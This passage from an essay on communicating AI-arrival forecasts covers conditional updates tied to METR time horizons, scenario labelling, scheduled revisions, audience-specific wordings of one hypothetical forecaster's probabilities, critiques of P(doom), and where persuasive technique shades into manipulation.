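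Forecasters can also explain what would change their minds. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the evidence that had led them to expect the automation of coding sooner. Much of it concerned METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

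Readers could check this reasoning, but it came after the evidence. It would be more convincing to name the signs in advance. Suppose the invented forecaster gives a 30% chance that the time horizon will double at least every four months through 2027. If it does, she will raise her chance of advanced AI by the end of 2033 from 50% to 75%. Her current forecast has to be the average of what she would believe in each case:

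0.50 = 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × *x*

so *x* is about 0.39. If the fast doubling doesn't happen, she therefore has to lower her chance to 39%. A forecaster who says that good results would shorten her timeline, but that disappointing ones wouldn't lengthen it, is contradicting herself.

The drawback is that the chosen sign can stop being useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider METR's measure the best single piece of evidence about the automation of coding, but they admit that it has flaws. If a forecaster abandons her chosen sign for a good reason, people may suspect that she did so because it contradicted her forecast.

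### Labelled scenarios

A scenario can show what a probability leaves out, such as who would control advanced AI and what might go wrong. But each added step makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. A vivid scenario can seem more likely than that.

The label should therefore call the story a scenario and give the probability that events will move at least as fast as they do in it. In the discussion under Ord's essay on AI timelines, one of the people behind *AI 2027* defended using the most likely year, as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The invented forecaster's percentiles are about 2029 and 2050, so by this standard she could set a story in 2030 but would have to present one set in 2028 as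 an unusually early case.

A reader in the same discussion replied that the public would remember only the year, and the coverage of *AI 2027* supports this worry. A title without a year would be safer, though it might attract fewer readers.

### Scheduled updates in both directions

Kokotajlo and colleagues began their April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and tentatively planned to publish an update every quarter. If people know that a forecaster reviews her dates every three months, a change may seem routine. An unexpected change can seem more like an admission of error, as it did when newspapers reported the group's longer timelines in January. This is plausible but untested, since the vaccine experiments measured how people reacted to one change, not to several over the years.

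The record should report the same statistic for the same event each time, with the old figure beside the new one and the reason for the change. It should include every forecast, because outside scorekeepers such as the AI Forecast Ledger choose which ones to grade. It should also distinguish changes due to new evidence from changes due to the passing of time. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the invented forecaster's chance of arrival by the end of 2033 falls from 50% to 0.40/0.90, or 44%, even if she has learned nothing else.

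Even scheduled updates could damage credibility if they are as large as some of the AI Futures Project's were in 2026.

### One forecast in four formats

A headline has room for about one of the invented forecaster's three probabilities:

> Even odds of advanced AI by 2033, forecaster says

This keeps the median and makes it clear that 2033 isn't a promise, but it leaves out both ends of the range and the definition of advanced AI. "Advanced AI could arrive by 2028" would also be true, but readers couldn't tell that she considers it improbable.

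On the radio, she could say:

> In ten equally likely futures, advanced AI arrives by 2028 in one, between 2029 and 2033 in four, between 2034 and 2055 in four, and after 2055 or never in one.

This sentence keeps all three probabilities and the chance that the event never happens. Westwood and colleagues cite research finding that people understand such counts better than the probability of a single event. But it leaves out the forecaster's reasons, and people who are half listening may remember only one of the dates.

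A minister has time for a paragraph:

> I put the chance of advanced AI, as defined in the annex, at 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2055. The remaining 10% covers a later arrival or none. These figures are my judgment, based on a short history of data, and equally informed people would give different ones. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles at least every four months through 2027, I expect to raise the 2033 figure from 50% to about 75%. Otherwise I expect to lower it to about 40%. I will review all the figures every quarter. My advice on what to do is in a separate note.

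The paragraph keeps the reasons and the sign to watch, and separates the forecast from the advice. But the minister may need a figure that isn't in it. In the earlier example of preparing for AI, the decision depended on the chance of arrival within five years. None of her three dates gives that chance, and a minister who used the 10% for 2028 instead would wrongly decide not to prepare. A table can include it:

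| By the end of | Chance that advanced AI has arrived | Chance that it arrives in this period |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | About 35% | About 25% |
| 2033 | 50% | About 15% |
| 2055 | 90% | 40% |
| Later or never | – | 10% |

The table is the best version for planning and the easiest to score later. But it again leaves out the reasons, and its neat rows may make a personal judgment look like the output of a tested model.

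Ord and his readers also looked for a short version. One reader had been telling friends that "it could well be between 2030 and 2040", but most people found this uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying instead that leading AI forecasters "can't rule out" an arrival before 2030 and think it likely by 2040.

Ord's wording is short enough for a conversation and serves as a warning that AI could arrive early. It fits the invented forecaster's estimates of a little under 20% before 2030 and about two thirds before 2040. But "can't rule out" could describe a 1% chance as well as a 20% one, and the wording doesn't cover what happens if 2040 passes. It also attributes one view to "leading AI forecasters" as a group, which hides how much they disagree. The forecaster could replace the first half with "there's about a one-in-ten chance by the end of 2028", which would add a few words.

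Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for applicants' test scores. For the invented forecaster, those would be roughly 2030, 2033 and the early 2040s. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. Nobody in the discussion had tested any of these versions, though testing them would be easy.

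### Whether the numbers help anyone decide

Better wording helps little if the estimate itself isn't useful. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) raises this doubt about estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hinton had called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

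Harford points out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and he doubts that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Planners at a mainframe company once forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so they could have been right about the total and still built the wrong machines.

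*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking for a rough figure is a quick way to learn how seriously someone takes the danger. An AI developer who says less than 1% may not know the arguments, while one who says 80% already accepts the danger, so the conversation can move on to what to do. This is a fair reason to open a conversation with the question, but it doesn't show that the answer helps anyone choose a policy.

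Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes the danger is very high, makes a more specific objection in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He argues that people with the same P(doom) may have completely different views of how AI works, and that the useful probability is one that depends on what people do. Suppose two advisers both put the risk at 10%, but one thinks a proposed law would cut it to 4% and the other thinks the law would change nothing. A minister deciding whether to pass the law needs their estimates of its effect, which the shared 10% doesn't include.

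Harford's objection is weaker against timelines, because the arrival date affects which preparations will be ready in time. But a timeline also depends on what people do, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown should state that condition in every version, including the headline.

Harford also describes a more practical approach, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can see whether the smaller disasters happen, and that may help them estimate the chance of larger ones.

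### False authority and hedges that nobody can refute

A probability can seem better supported than it is. In the election experiment, an expected vote share of 55% gave an 87% chance of winning, which implies a typical forecasting error of about 4.4 percentage points. If the forecaster assumed half that error, the chance would rise to 99%. Someone who sees only the 99% can't tell that it depends on an optimistic assumption. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to test such forecasts properly. Forecasts of the arrival of advanced AI are even harder to test.

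*Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to a strange claim about AI may lead them to reject both. The experiments on stated uncertainty give some reason to doubt this, since numerical ranges did little harm to trust. But those experiments mostly involved familiar subjects such as unemployment.

Avoiding numbers creates the opposite problem, because no outcome could contradict a forecaster who says that advanced AI "may" arrive "in the coming years". The invented forecaster's wide range is also hard to refute, but people can still compare it with other forecasts. If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2028, a rival who gave that a 60% chance will have rated it six times as likely as she did with her 10%.

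### Where technique becomes manipulation

A forecaster can honestly drop "I'm not sure, but" before a probability, because the probability already conveys the doubt. Stating the probability in a commanding voice is less clearly honest. She may be confident that 50% is her best estimate, yet know that equally informed people would say 30% or 70%. If she expects listeners to infer from her manner that the figure is well established, she is misleading them, even though every word is true.

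A forecaster can test a technique by asking whether it would still work if her audience knew why she was using it. Putting numbers beside words passes, because she can openly explain that people misread the words. Leaving out expert disagreement to protect her reputation fails. Always quoting her 90% chance by 2055 rather than her 50% chance by 2033, simply because audiences like high probabilities, also fails.

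Another test is whether the technique helps good forecasters more than bad ones. A public record does, because it shows who is often wrong. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people kept most of the benefit of a confident manner even after performing badly. Ranges are in between. Gaertig and Simmons found that adding an interval made even random advice more persuasive, but people can check an interval later. A technique that fails this test isn't necessarily dishonest, but a forecaster who uses it should also give people a way to find out whether she deserves their trust.

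If a forecaster exaggerates her confidence for the public's benefit, listeners have no way to tell her apart from her overconfident rivals. She might argue that those rivals use every trick available and that the public will be worse off if it listens to them instead of her. But they can make the same argument, and many of them sincerely believe the public needs to hear them. Her concern about being ignored can still justify working on her delivery, since a good forecast is useless if nobody hears it.
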